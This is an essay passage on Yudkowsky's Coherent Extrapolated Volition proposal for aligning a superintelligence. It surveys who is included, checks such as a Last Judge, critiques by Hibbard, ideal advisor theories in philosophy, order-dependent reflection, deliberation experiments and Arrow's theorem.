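*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes a circle of researchers who often say that if you do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. The paper avoids using CEV as an example because many people hear it as a competing political programme. If they do, CEV may struggle to serve as a neutral option that rivals can accept.

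### Whose wishes count

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky would include every living human with equal weight. He leaves out animals, partly because including them might be a mistake that the programmers could not undo. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as ruling over other animals that suffer. If people would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, their extrapolated volitions can give animals one. In the meantime, people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. He rejects including every intelligent species in the universe for similar reasons, since many might have wishes as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's.

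But most of this reasoning also supports extrapolating only the volitions of the people who built the AI. Other people's wishes might contain something horrible too, and if the builders would want on reflection to include everyone, their own extrapolated volitions could do that. Yudkowsky noticed this problem and gave a political answer. Living people, unlike animals and distant aliens, can support a project, tolerate it or fight it, and excluding them gives them a reason to fight.

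The dead are a harder case, since their wishes would be much less alien and some of them helped make the project possible. Yudkowsky leaves them out because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary, and the living can still choose to include them.

Infants and uncontacted tribes can't complain about their exclusion either, but Yudkowsky includes them. He thinks ignoring powerless people who are alive would be worse than ignoring the dead. These powerless people will also live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence if it ignored them. But many animals will live in that future too, and their human defenders might also take offence. The boundary seems to depend largely on whom people with power would expect it to include. That may be a reasonable basis for a truce, but someone who thinks animals deserve a say in their own right has little reason to consider it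 fair.

A reader of the 2004 essay asked whether a few unusually wise people might have a better vision for humanity than everyone together. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom and searched for people who met it would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people might not be good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and it could do that for everyone.

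A commenter on the Arbital page disputed that people would obviously agree on giving every living person equal weight. People could argue instead for including every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate, or everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their current influence in the world. If the purpose is to avoid conflict, the commenter wrote, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. Equal weights drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. If a team of 100 extrapolated only its own members, for example, each would have 1% of the influence. If the team included all of the roughly eight billion people alive, each member's share would be about 80 million times smaller.

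The commenter also considered the reply that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that the shares hardly matter. That may be true for people who only want happy, ordinary lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for resources no matter how plentiful resources are. Someone replied on the page by pointing to the passages on selfish majorities and on whom to include, but doubted that they would satisfy the commenter. Those passages explain why "everyone alive" is a simple boundary, but not why the people who would lose the most influence should accept it. The objection doesn't settle whether equal weights are fair, but it makes them seem a less obvious choice.

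### Why start with a collective procedure?

An AI could also extrapolate each person separately and give them what they would want for themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might end up with such an arrangement but did not want to start with it. Extrapolated humanity could use a collective procedure to set up an individual one, but people who each controlled only their own affairs could not change the rules they all lived under. Starting with the individual arrangement would therefore require the programmers to decide what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and to get it right on the first try.

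Yudkowsky's main example was infants. The idea that a baby should grow into an adult comes from its genes and its parents, and he thought it was absent from a six-month-old's mind. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might turn it into a very powerful infant that never became recognisably human. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not retain enough of their earlier minds to want what others would call a rescue. If the AI extrapolated each person separately, nobody else's opinion would count. Yudkowsky thought this would be a bad result, but he did not want the starting procedure to settle the question, because a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

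One reader was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce a minority, and wanted certain rights to hold regardless of what anyone thought. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever replaced the first procedure, but refused to write one himself because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. When the reader said that libertarians don't impose their views on others, Yudkowsky replied that they then shouldn't impose libertarianism on humankind. He admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion.

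Moving from a collective procedure to an individual one may be possible, but only if the people who control the collective one agree. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* begins with a population in which 51% agree about everything. Suppose the AI must satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires it to pick any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. The 51% then get their first choice every time, even if it is terrible for everyone else. CEV also considers how strongly people want things, so a bare majority might not be enough, but a large and determined one could still impose its first choice.

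### If most people were selfish

Yudkowsky had a quick reply to people who think most of humanity is rotten. They must be comparing humanity with something better, and that standard came from a human mind, so extrapolation can build on it. This proves only that some people have the standard. He then considered a world in which only 20% of people care about kindness or would come to. The other 80% would not vote for their own misery, but they might agree that anyone can do what they like with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. They might also exclude the 20% from the procedure.

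*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful. It suggests that Putin would probably not still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer needed to hold on to Russia, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact he liked. Much cruelty serves some other purpose, such as staying in power, and might stop once that purpose was gone. This reasoning doesn't cover people who enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and the essay's title claims only that the result is "probably" not that bad.

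In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers who foresaw a selfish outcome could refuse it but not steer it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After refusing, they might start again from an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He suggested a limit of three attempts, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

### Checking the answer without choosing it

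Someone has to know what the AI is about to do to use an off switch sensibly. Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks once at the predicted outcome and may only allow or stop it. But he doubted that anyone could do this well. He asked what an American from 1800 would make of the country in 2000. An abolitionist would be glad to see the end of slavery, but might be disgusted enough by interracial marriage to wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea. Any future that includes moral progress will probably contain something that horrifies people today, so a judge who stopped everything horrifying would stop the good futures too.

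The builders need to examine the output to find mistakes, but each time they look, they have another chance to replace humanity's wishes with their own. Yudkowsky later returned to the Greeks to explain this conflict. If the Greeks look at the result before running it, they may be appalled by the lack of glorious deaths and override it, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips.

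Letting the judge answer only yes or no removes some of the programmers' temptation to adjust the system to their taste, as long as they learn nothing else. Yudkowsky suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers could not ask what was wrong. The judge could still make a bad decision, or see something in the predicted future that manipulates anyone who looks at it. In 2004, Yudkowsky was not sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he left that question to a theory he had not finished.

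His three-stage check gives the decision to the contributors' extrapolated volition instead. He designed it for an extreme case in which 90% of extrapolated humanity wants to legalise owning artificial people as slaves, strongly enough to outweigh the minority's objections. In that case, the contributors' reasons for sharing control no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the slaves, and the 90% have done nothing to help or permit the project. The contributors also would not regard the collective judgement as wiser than their own.

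The AI would weight the contributors by how much they contributed. It would also have to ignore some of what the extrapolated people think. If they worried about failing the check, they might change their answer to pass, so the AI would remove that worry. It would also remove any hope the contributors had of getting something better by rejecting the result, because they should reject it only if it is too horrible to allow.

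Yudkowsky thinks people can't reasonably complain when the second attempt leaves out their ruthless side, because that side would do the same to everyone else. If the contributors reject the second result too, he says fairness doesn't oblige them to run a machine they would regret building.

Choosing among the check's three possible endings takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Yudkowsky was willing to give the programmers the same amount of influence in 2004, when he allowed them three attempts. This is very little control over the details, but far more than anyone outside the project would have.

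The check also relies on the method it is supposed to check. If the AI extrapolates people badly, it may get both humanity's wishes and the contributors' approval wrong. A living judge might notice such a mistake, but could also reject a good future out of present-day prejudice.

### Who would be in control?

These safeguards work only if careful builders keep control of their machine. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that was unrealistic and had already objected to the Singularity Institute's earlier work on these grounds in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). He expected wealthy corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and give them goals that served profit or political and military power. He wanted a public movement to force governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development. Yudkowsky had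 written that he expected any such regulations to be unworkable, and Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, repeated the charge against CEV under its original name. He doubted that the Institute could build a true AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he predicted, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued. As a precedent, he cited the case of George Davida, an engineering professor who had filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard acknowledged that the government had since mostly stopped trying to suppress encryption research, so the precedent is weaker than he made it sound. But a superintelligence would be worth far more to a government than an encryption device. CEV describes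 what conscientious builders should do with their power, but it includes no way to stop someone else from taking that power.

Some of Hibbard's other objections rest on misunderstandings. He said that an AI that fills the solar system with smiley faces must be too stupid to recognise people, but Yudkowsky's point was that it could recognise them and still have no reason to care. He also accused Yudkowsky of calculating a "final" volition for humanity, although Yudkowsky expected people to replace CEV or take over its decisions by voting. Hibbard made a stronger objection when he asked what values would guide the AI while it was still learning, before it could extrapolate anyone's volition. He proposed training an AI to increase long-term human happiness through continuing interaction with people. That would let it respond to what people do, but would require the builders to decide in advance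 that happiness is the right thing to measure.

Hibbard also asked what would happen if CEV failed to find a coherent answer, which he thought likely, and shut itself down. Other groups could still build a superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could stop at any point before the final decision and leave humanity no worse off. But he also believed that less careful groups would eventually build something lethal, so a safe shutdown would leave that danger in place. Yudkowsky's later plan partly addresses this, since a Task AGI would remove the immediate danger before anyone attempted CEV. However, a small team would then have a machine powerful enough to do that, and Hibbard expected the government to seize such a machine.

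## Is there a definite answer to what a person would want if they knew more?

Even careful builders who kept control of their machine would have to give it a question that has an answer. Which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was is such a question, because he already wants the diamond and lacks only that fact. It is much less clear that there is an answer to what Fred would want after he had learned everything, thought for decades and become the person he hopes to be. If there is no answer for Fred alone, combining his wishes with everyone else's won't create one.

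### Idealised desire in moral philosophy

Philosophers asked a similar question long before anyone planned to put it to an AI. On one simple theory, what is good for people is getting what they desire, but this fails for someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) describe how philosophers tried to repair the theory. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him.

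Defining what is good for a person as what they would want if they knew everything solves the bleach case but causes problems in others. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts. A version of them who already knew everything would have no desire to look it up, so the theory implies that doing so would not be good for them. Later philosophers therefore asked what the informed version would advise the ordinary one to do.

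Peter Railton gave a precise version in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. The informed person would have no use for a list of film times, for example, but he would want his ordinary self to look at one. Connie Rosati, who became one of the main critics of such theories, named them ideal advisor theories.

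Other philosophers have proposed similar theories. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines the facts vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Railton's advisor, by contrast, is a version of the person who needs the advice. Richard Brandt asked in 1979 which of a person's desires would survive if that person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts. In 1994, Michael Smith applied the idea to reasons for action, proposing that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do. He expected all fully rational people to agree about that. If Smith was right, CEV's question has one answer for everyone. Railton's theory allows the answer to differ from person to person, and CEV resembles it in starting from particular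 people as they are.

Yudkowsky's own view is about what is right, not only what is good for someone. In his writing on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true, he proposed that people who ask what is right are asking what an extrapolated version of themselves would want, insofar as they are asking anything meaningful. On this view, a drug that made everyone enjoy killing would not make killing right, because "right" refers to what would develop from people's present minds, not their drugged ones. He could therefore describe CEV as the "literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with a superintelligence that people know how to align.

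His claim makes it more important that the question has a definite answer. If extrapolation were only evidence about what is right, then when two extrapolations conflicted, at least one would be wrong. But if what is right simply is what the extrapolated self wants, and two extrapolated selves want different things, nothing else could make one of them correct.

Muehlhauser and Williamson try to defend CEV against this difficulty. An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. They instead treat the individual part of CEV, which they call Personal CEV, as a technique for finding out what is good for a person, and it only needs to be accurate enough for the AI to make the world what Yudkowsky called a "Nice Place to Live". This is a fair point about how much accuracy the builders need, but it doesn't show that there is a definite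 answer for the technique to find. If Yudkowsky's metaethics is correct, the technique measures what an extrapolated self would wish, and the philosophers were disputing how to define that self.

### Sobel's four objections

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that it is unworkable to identify a person's good with what they would prefer if fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise four of his objections and test each against CEV.

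The "too many voices" objection is that people's outlooks change with age, so an advisor based on someone at twenty may disagree with one based on the same person at sixty. Choosing one of the two seems arbitrary. Combining them requires a way to compare how much each cares, which is as hard as comparing the feelings of two people. The claim that all the advisors would agree needs an argument. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this is as much of a problem for CEV as for the philosophers.

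Two more objections concern experience. Sobel held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery, for example, may never learn what city life is like for a person who has always lived there. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life, along with thousands of others, may be very unlike living it, so the advisor could still misjudge it. He also thought the process might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane may not help, because every advisor similar enough to speak for the original person might go mad.

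Sobel's last objection is that the advisor may decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Suppose the advisor's life is worth 100, the ordinary life 40 and death 0. On this scale, the ordinary person should stay alive. But an advisor who is used to 100 may feel anything less as a loss, and score the ordinary life at 40 − 100 = −60. If death still scores 0, because there would be nobody left to feel the loss, the advisor recommends death. People sometimes think this way about life after a severe brain injury. They compare it with the life they have now, and may fail to see how good it could be.

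Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament, based on Bostrom's model of delegates who bargain. The AI simulates many versions of one person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to the parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This gives the AI a way to combine the voices, and it avoids the amnesia because no member has to live more than one life.

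They admit that the parliament may do little about the advisor who recommends death, and it has problems of its own. No member can compare their life with all the others. If most of the paths end in madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Accurate simulations of people might also be conscious, and the AI would then have duties towards them. A commenter on the article asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as a final answer to the same conflicts between people. This is a good question, because a parliament always returns a result, but that result may depend on which voting rule the designers choose.

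Another comment has better replies to some of the objections. Most people would not want an AI to give them heroin just because they would think it an excellent idea once addicted. An advisor could know exactly how strongly the addict would want the drug without sharing the desire. If so, living a life is not always the best way to judge it, and the amnesia may be unnecessary. The same commenter would build the advisor to score outcomes rather than gains and losses, while still knowing how the ordinary person would react to them. Such an advisor would score the ordinary life in the illustration at 40. People who judge by gains and losses can already end up with circular preferences, so the designers would have to correct for this anyway.

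These repairs make Sobel's objections less damaging for a machine than for a definition. But each repair requires the designers to decide which of a person's reactions the advisor should share and which it should only know about, and an AI that shares too few of them will no longer represent that person.

### Why listen to the advisor?

Rosati argued that acquiring all the knowledge and experience the theory requires might change a person's character so much that she would no longer care about the same things, and it is not obvious why the original person should accept her as an authority. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes the intuition behind desire-based theories, which is that the goals we use to judge how well someone's life has gone must not be "completely alien to the agent's own ends and goals". These theories appealed to people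 because they tied a person's good to that person's own desires, but the desires she would have with full information may be too different from her own to preserve that connection.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information. A human brain could not hold it all, so this version, "galaxy Joe", has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that the present Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe describes it as a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. He considers the alternative, a field of happy puppies, a terrible mistake.

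The present Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But he would also agree after being brainwashed, so his later agreement can't show that galaxy Joe is right. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should be careful with wishes like galaxy Joe's because of their distance, his measure of how hard a wish would be to explain. But the wishes of a very wise Joe and a ruined one might both be impossible to explain, and distance would not distinguish them.

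A defender of the theory can reply that people often welcome changes in their desires when they learn more, and that they already trust their better-informed selves in ordinary matters. Carlsmith is also tempted to ask how he would feel if he "really understood". But he points out that one could also enlarge an ant's mind until it knew everything, and few people would think the result had much authority over what is good for ants. He doesn't claim that the same is true of humans, but he wants to know what makes them different.

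The philosopher David Enoch questioned whether people who base value on desire have any reason to idealise those desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes his comparison with reading a watch. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to improve the mechanism. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should correct the desires first. Enoch concluded that these theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to use people's actual desires, but then they must say that drinking bleach is good for a person who wants to drink it. Idealised desires give more believable answers, but only someone who thinks there is an independent truth about value has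 a reason to use them.

Sobel had earlier criticised full information, but he thought that idealising had a reasonable purpose. Desires are about something, and a person can be mistaken about what that thing is like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would clear their palate between samples and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not spoil the first one. The tester wants the person's preference to respond to the ice cream itself, which makes sense even if no flavour is correct.

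Enoch had already conceded that his argument is not a problem for theorists who present their view as a revision of how people think about value, and Sobel notes that many of them do. Enoch replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's argument gives CEV a good reason for its clause about knowing more, but a weaker reason for the clause about being "more the people we wished we were", since a person can know exactly what cruelty is like and still wish to enjoy it less.

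### The same arguments in a different order

A person who knew all the facts and had heard every argument could still reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she heard the arguments. Suppose Nora gives weight w to the welfare of strangers and 1 − w to her family's, and starts with w = 0.5. She will hear two arguments. One is that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger's child matters as much as her own. If it convinces her, w rises to 0.8. The other is that love for particular people is the basis of all moral concern, so she should distrust any theory that weakens it. If it convinces her, w falls to 0.2.

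Whether an argument convinces her depends on what she already thinks. The argument from distance convinces her only if w is at least 0.4, because below that she takes its conclusion as proof that the argument is flawed. The argument from love convinces her only if w is at most 0.6, because above that it sounds to her like an excuse for selfishness.

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | After hearing both again |
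|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance, then love | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Love, then distance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both Noras have heard the same arguments and know the same facts. Neither will change her mind if she hears the arguments again, and each can explain where the other went wrong. Averaging 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.5, which neither Nora now believes, though Nora did before she heard either argument.

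This person is invented, and real people might behave differently. If the argument from distance convinced her at any value of w, she would end at 0.8 in both orders, and extrapolation would have a definite answer. So order dependence is partly a factual question about how minds respond to arguments. Carlsmith thinks real lives often depend on order. Someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state, read Seneca and make new friends, and so acquire values that another chance meeting would not have given them. He doesn't know whether this dependence would persist after ideal reflection, and he thinks it is a substantial assumption that it would not.

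Yudkowsky had expected some of this, since in his account small accidents in Fred's education produced different Freds. Under his rule for spread, the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish, the AI should not pick one of them, but it can still act on whatever wishes they share. Suppose one policy benefits Nora's family by 1 and strangers by 1. Both Noras favour it, because its value is w + (1 − w) = 1 whatever w is. Another policy harms her family by 1 and benefits strangers by 2, so its value is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, which is 1.4 for one Nora and −0.4 for the other. Under the rule, the AI may carry out the first policy but should leave the second for the real Nora to decide.

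That is a sensible way to avoid making Nora's choice for her, but the spread in her wishes would remain even if the AI knew exactly where each order leads. The AI also needs to know what share of the possible Noras end up in each place. If it shuffles the arguments at random, half of the Noras may end up at 0.8. If it follows the books she would probably have chosen for herself, the figure may be 95%, which could be enough to act on. Yudkowsky's rule gives no way to choose between these methods.

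Low spread also does not show that a conclusion is good. Carlsmith considers the possibility that some idea always takes over his extrapolated selves, whatever they do to avoid it, and is still in some sense wrong. The selves would all agree, so the AI would record almost no spread. Yudkowsky's rule specifies how cautiously the AI should act on the paths it has included, but not which paths to include.

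### Choosing how to improve someone

Carlsmith illustrates this last problem with a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns readers into egoists. A man who considers himself an altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that he would then consider the change an insight. The AI has to decide whether the extrapolated version of him should read it. Excluding influences that would work whatever their message, such as a speaker who could convince you of anything, may not solve the problem. That rule might also exclude people's attachments to their families and home towns, since they would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere, and it might allow a harmful book that works only because of what is in it.

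Designers could look for a standard that doesn't depend on what the person thinks, and Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate. But if a person can't decide which of two conflicting desires to give up based on the facts they have now, there is little reason to think that more facts would help. Designers usually add further conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood, and then they must explain why a calm mood is better than an excited one.

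They could instead use the person's own opinions about how to improve, but many people have no settled opinion about this, or have several that conflict. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about one's desires should take priority over the desires themselves. If a woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes that she didn't, she has both desires, and most idealised versions of her keep only the kinder one. Some people would also choose badly; for example, someone might be willing to look at a pattern of dots that would reprogram them.

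The obvious remedy, using the procedure that the person would choose if they were wiser, also requires a definition of "wiser". The improved person's approval of the procedure isn't enough, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing for leading to paperclips. The designers could add checks, but they still wouldn't know when to stop. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of him would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

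The clauses of CEV rely on all of these approaches. Yudkowsky proposes to escape the circle by repeating the improvement until the answer stops changing. This lets the procedure end, but both Noras had also stopped changing, so a stable answer may not be the only one.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. The early steps would make urgent changes that most people could agree are improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable, and that it made sense to trust such a process more than our present selves. The commenter acknowledged that even simple steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others, and that the hard questions would return once the urgent problems were dealt with.

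### Where the question has an answer

Extrapolation works best when it corrects a factual mistake, as it does for Fred. Carlsmith's example is Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Carlsmith lists seven other people whose desires might be mistaken, and thinks none of them fits this pattern as neatly.

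Denny's case is harder to classify. He knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined the lives more vividly, he would give the money away. He isn't wrong about any fact, so someone must decide whether vivid imagination improves his judgement, and whether he should imagine the music just as vividly. A designer could try many reasonable versions of this exercise. If Denny chose the charity in nearly all of them, the designer could fairly say that, on reflection, he would want to give the money away.

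There may be no answer yet for someone who is deciding what sort of person to become. Nobody has shown that the man wondering whether to read the egoist novel must have a hidden preference that settles the question. An AI could tell him accurately what he would think if he read the novel and what he would think if he didn't, and he would still have to choose.

Carlsmith once thought that following one's idealised values was a safe policy under several theories of ethics. If there are objective values and reflection leads to them, a person who reflects will find them. If reflection doesn't lead there, the person has nothing better to try. And if idealised values are the only kind there are, following them is correct by definition. He became less confident because this argument assumes that a person has one procedure for idealising themselves. He now thinks people partly create their values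 by choosing them. When a friend worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to follow that self.

Carlsmith still thinks idealised selves are useful. People can consult them as advisors and trust some more than others. The selves don't have to agree about everything for some answers to be clear, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Probably few versions of Carlsmith would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did either, even if those versions disagreed about everything else.

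This strengthens the case for the modest form of CEV that Yudkowsky hoped people would choose. An AI that only prevents obvious catastrophes needs just the conclusions that nearly every reasonable extrapolation of a person would share, so the two Noras could still differ about strangers. The case for letting the AI rebuild the world to suit someone's final values is much weaker, because the result could depend on which argument the AI happened to give its model of that person first.

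## Would different people's extrapolated wishes agree, and how would they be combined?

If one person can end up with different values depending on the order in which she hears the same arguments, eight billion people are unlikely to end up with a single set. CEV requires only enough agreement for an AI that acts solely on shared wishes to do something worthwhile, and a rule for handling disagreement.

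### Reasons to expect some agreement

CEV doesn't force people's wishes to cohere, but Yudkowsky thought many disagreements might disappear on their own. Some rest on different guesses about the facts and would shrink if people knew more. Others come from poor reasoning or from impulses people would rather not have.

But learning can also create disagreement. Suppose two neighbours both support a new dam, one because she thinks it will protect the river's fish and the other because he wants cheaper electricity. If the dam would provide the electricity but kill the fish, learning this would end their agreement. The argument from factual error shows that some present disagreements would vanish, but not how many new ones would replace them.

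Yudkowsky also thought that when people's wishes are combined, goodwill adds up while hatreds cancel out. He argued that the hatred between Israelis and Palestinians, or between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, sets their wishes against each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

A minority who wish everyone well can be enough to defeat a proposal to harm one group. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 people, each with one rival group. If everyone hates their rivals, a proposal to harm any one group gets 100 votes in favour from its rivals and 100 against from its members. If ten people in each group instead wish everyone well, the proposal gets only 90 votes in favour and 190 against, because the 90 well-wishers in the other groups side with the threatened group.

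If the other nine groups all hate the same one, however, the proposal to harm it gets 810 votes in favour and still only 190 against. Hatreds cancel only if people hate different groups, and persecuted minorities have often faced many enemies at once. The 190 might still win if the AI counted strength of feeling, since people usually care more about not being harmed than about harming others. Or the hatred might fade as people became more like the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky hoped it would, but goodwill's advantage in the vote count doesn't guarantee it.

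People who expect agreement also tend to expect that everyone will come to agree with them. In Yudkowsky's story, al-Qaeda programmers worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to come to believe in Islam. An atheist could accept the same procedure, hoping for the opposite result. This makes CEV easier to agree on in advance, but it also makes people's confidence in convergence poor evidence that it will happen.

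Some disagreements also don't need to be resolved. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple are in conflict if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. An AI with enough resources might satisfy people who still disagree about almost everything. But more resources would not help if one person wants to eat meat and another wants nobody anywhere to eat it.

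Where wishes conflict and more resources won't help, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. This is sensible for a disagreement about pizza toppings, but it is less neutral when one side already has its way. If half of extrapolated humanity wanted to end animal farming and half wanted to keep it, an AI that did nothing would leave the farms running. Inaction still lets people go on arguing and change the result later.

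### The case against a hidden common goal

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden objective, such as minimising suffering, that everyone's better self would endorse. On that view, which they associate with Yudkowsky's essay, all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They think real societies contain a lot of disagreement that "cannot be argued away", and that people live together anyway because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They suspect that trying to align everyone may do more harm than good, since one group may end up imposing its values on others.

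Their alternative is a theory of appropriateness, the shared sense of how to behave in a given situation. Much of what counts as appropriate is arbitrary and depends on context. A comedy writer and a nursery teacher should not talk the same way, and friends may take turns paying for dinner while strangers split the bill. People follow many of these conventions because others did before them, and approve or disapprove of each other accordingly, so learning more facts would not reveal, for example, the correct distance to stand from someone in conversation.

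This is not quite a fair description of Yudkowsky's position. He thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality existed, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. Extrapolated people could also choose to replace the first procedure with a legislature or any other way of settling disputes.

The objection is stronger against the hope that CEV would accomplish much. If most of what people care about is local conventions and compromises, the part all of humanity agrees on may be small. The objection also raises the question of why people should let an AI choose their institutions when they already have some that work. A supporter of CEV could answer that existing institutions reflect old imbalances of power, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared norms can stabilise bad behaviour too. The ancient Greeks, for example, kept slaves even though they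 had ways of resolving conflicts.

### What happens when people talk

Nobody can observe extrapolated people, but researchers have studied what happens when ordinary people learn about an issue and discuss it. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn describe an experiment in which more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. The researchers surveyed them before and after, and put the same questions to a control group that did not attend. Participants' views on policy became much less polarised, and supporters of the two parties disliked each other less afterwards.

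David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found nearly the opposite in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. Members of each group came to agree more with each other, but the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the gap between the cities grew.

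The two experiments differed in many ways, including their length, so the mix of people may not explain the whole difference in results. But they suggest that agreement depends partly on whom people talk to. This matters for the clause in CEV about people who "had grown up farther together". An AI might find several incompatible moralities, each confidently held, if it predicted how each country would develop by itself, and fewer if it predicted how people would develop if everybody mixed.

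Discussion can also make a disagreement easier to settle without reducing it. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean analysed opinion polls taken before and after organised deliberation. They found that people's preferences came closer to fitting on a single line afterwards, though people did not generally agree more about what to do. On such a line, which might run from low to high spending, each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it.

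All of this is weak evidence about extrapolation, because a weekend of discussion is far shorter than fifty years of reflection, and a person who changes her mind about a policy may have kept the same values. Projects that collect values from the public have the same limit, since they record what people think now. Still, the evidence counts against assuming that discussion always brings people together or always drives them apart.

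### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If people still disagree after extrapolation, the AI needs a way to combine their wishes. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people who want juice when you can bring only one kind. Ideally, you would bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you can find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or something similar to decide whose preference wins. Writing a rule that works for any number of people and any set of options is much harder.

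In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of one natural kind can meet a few modest requirements. He assumed that each person ranks the options, and looked for a way to derive what a review reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022) calls a "social ordering" from those rankings. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule can do all of the following:

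- work for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- always produce a complete ranking for the group, with no loops;
- rank one option above another whenever everyone does;
- rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two;
- avoid making one person a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

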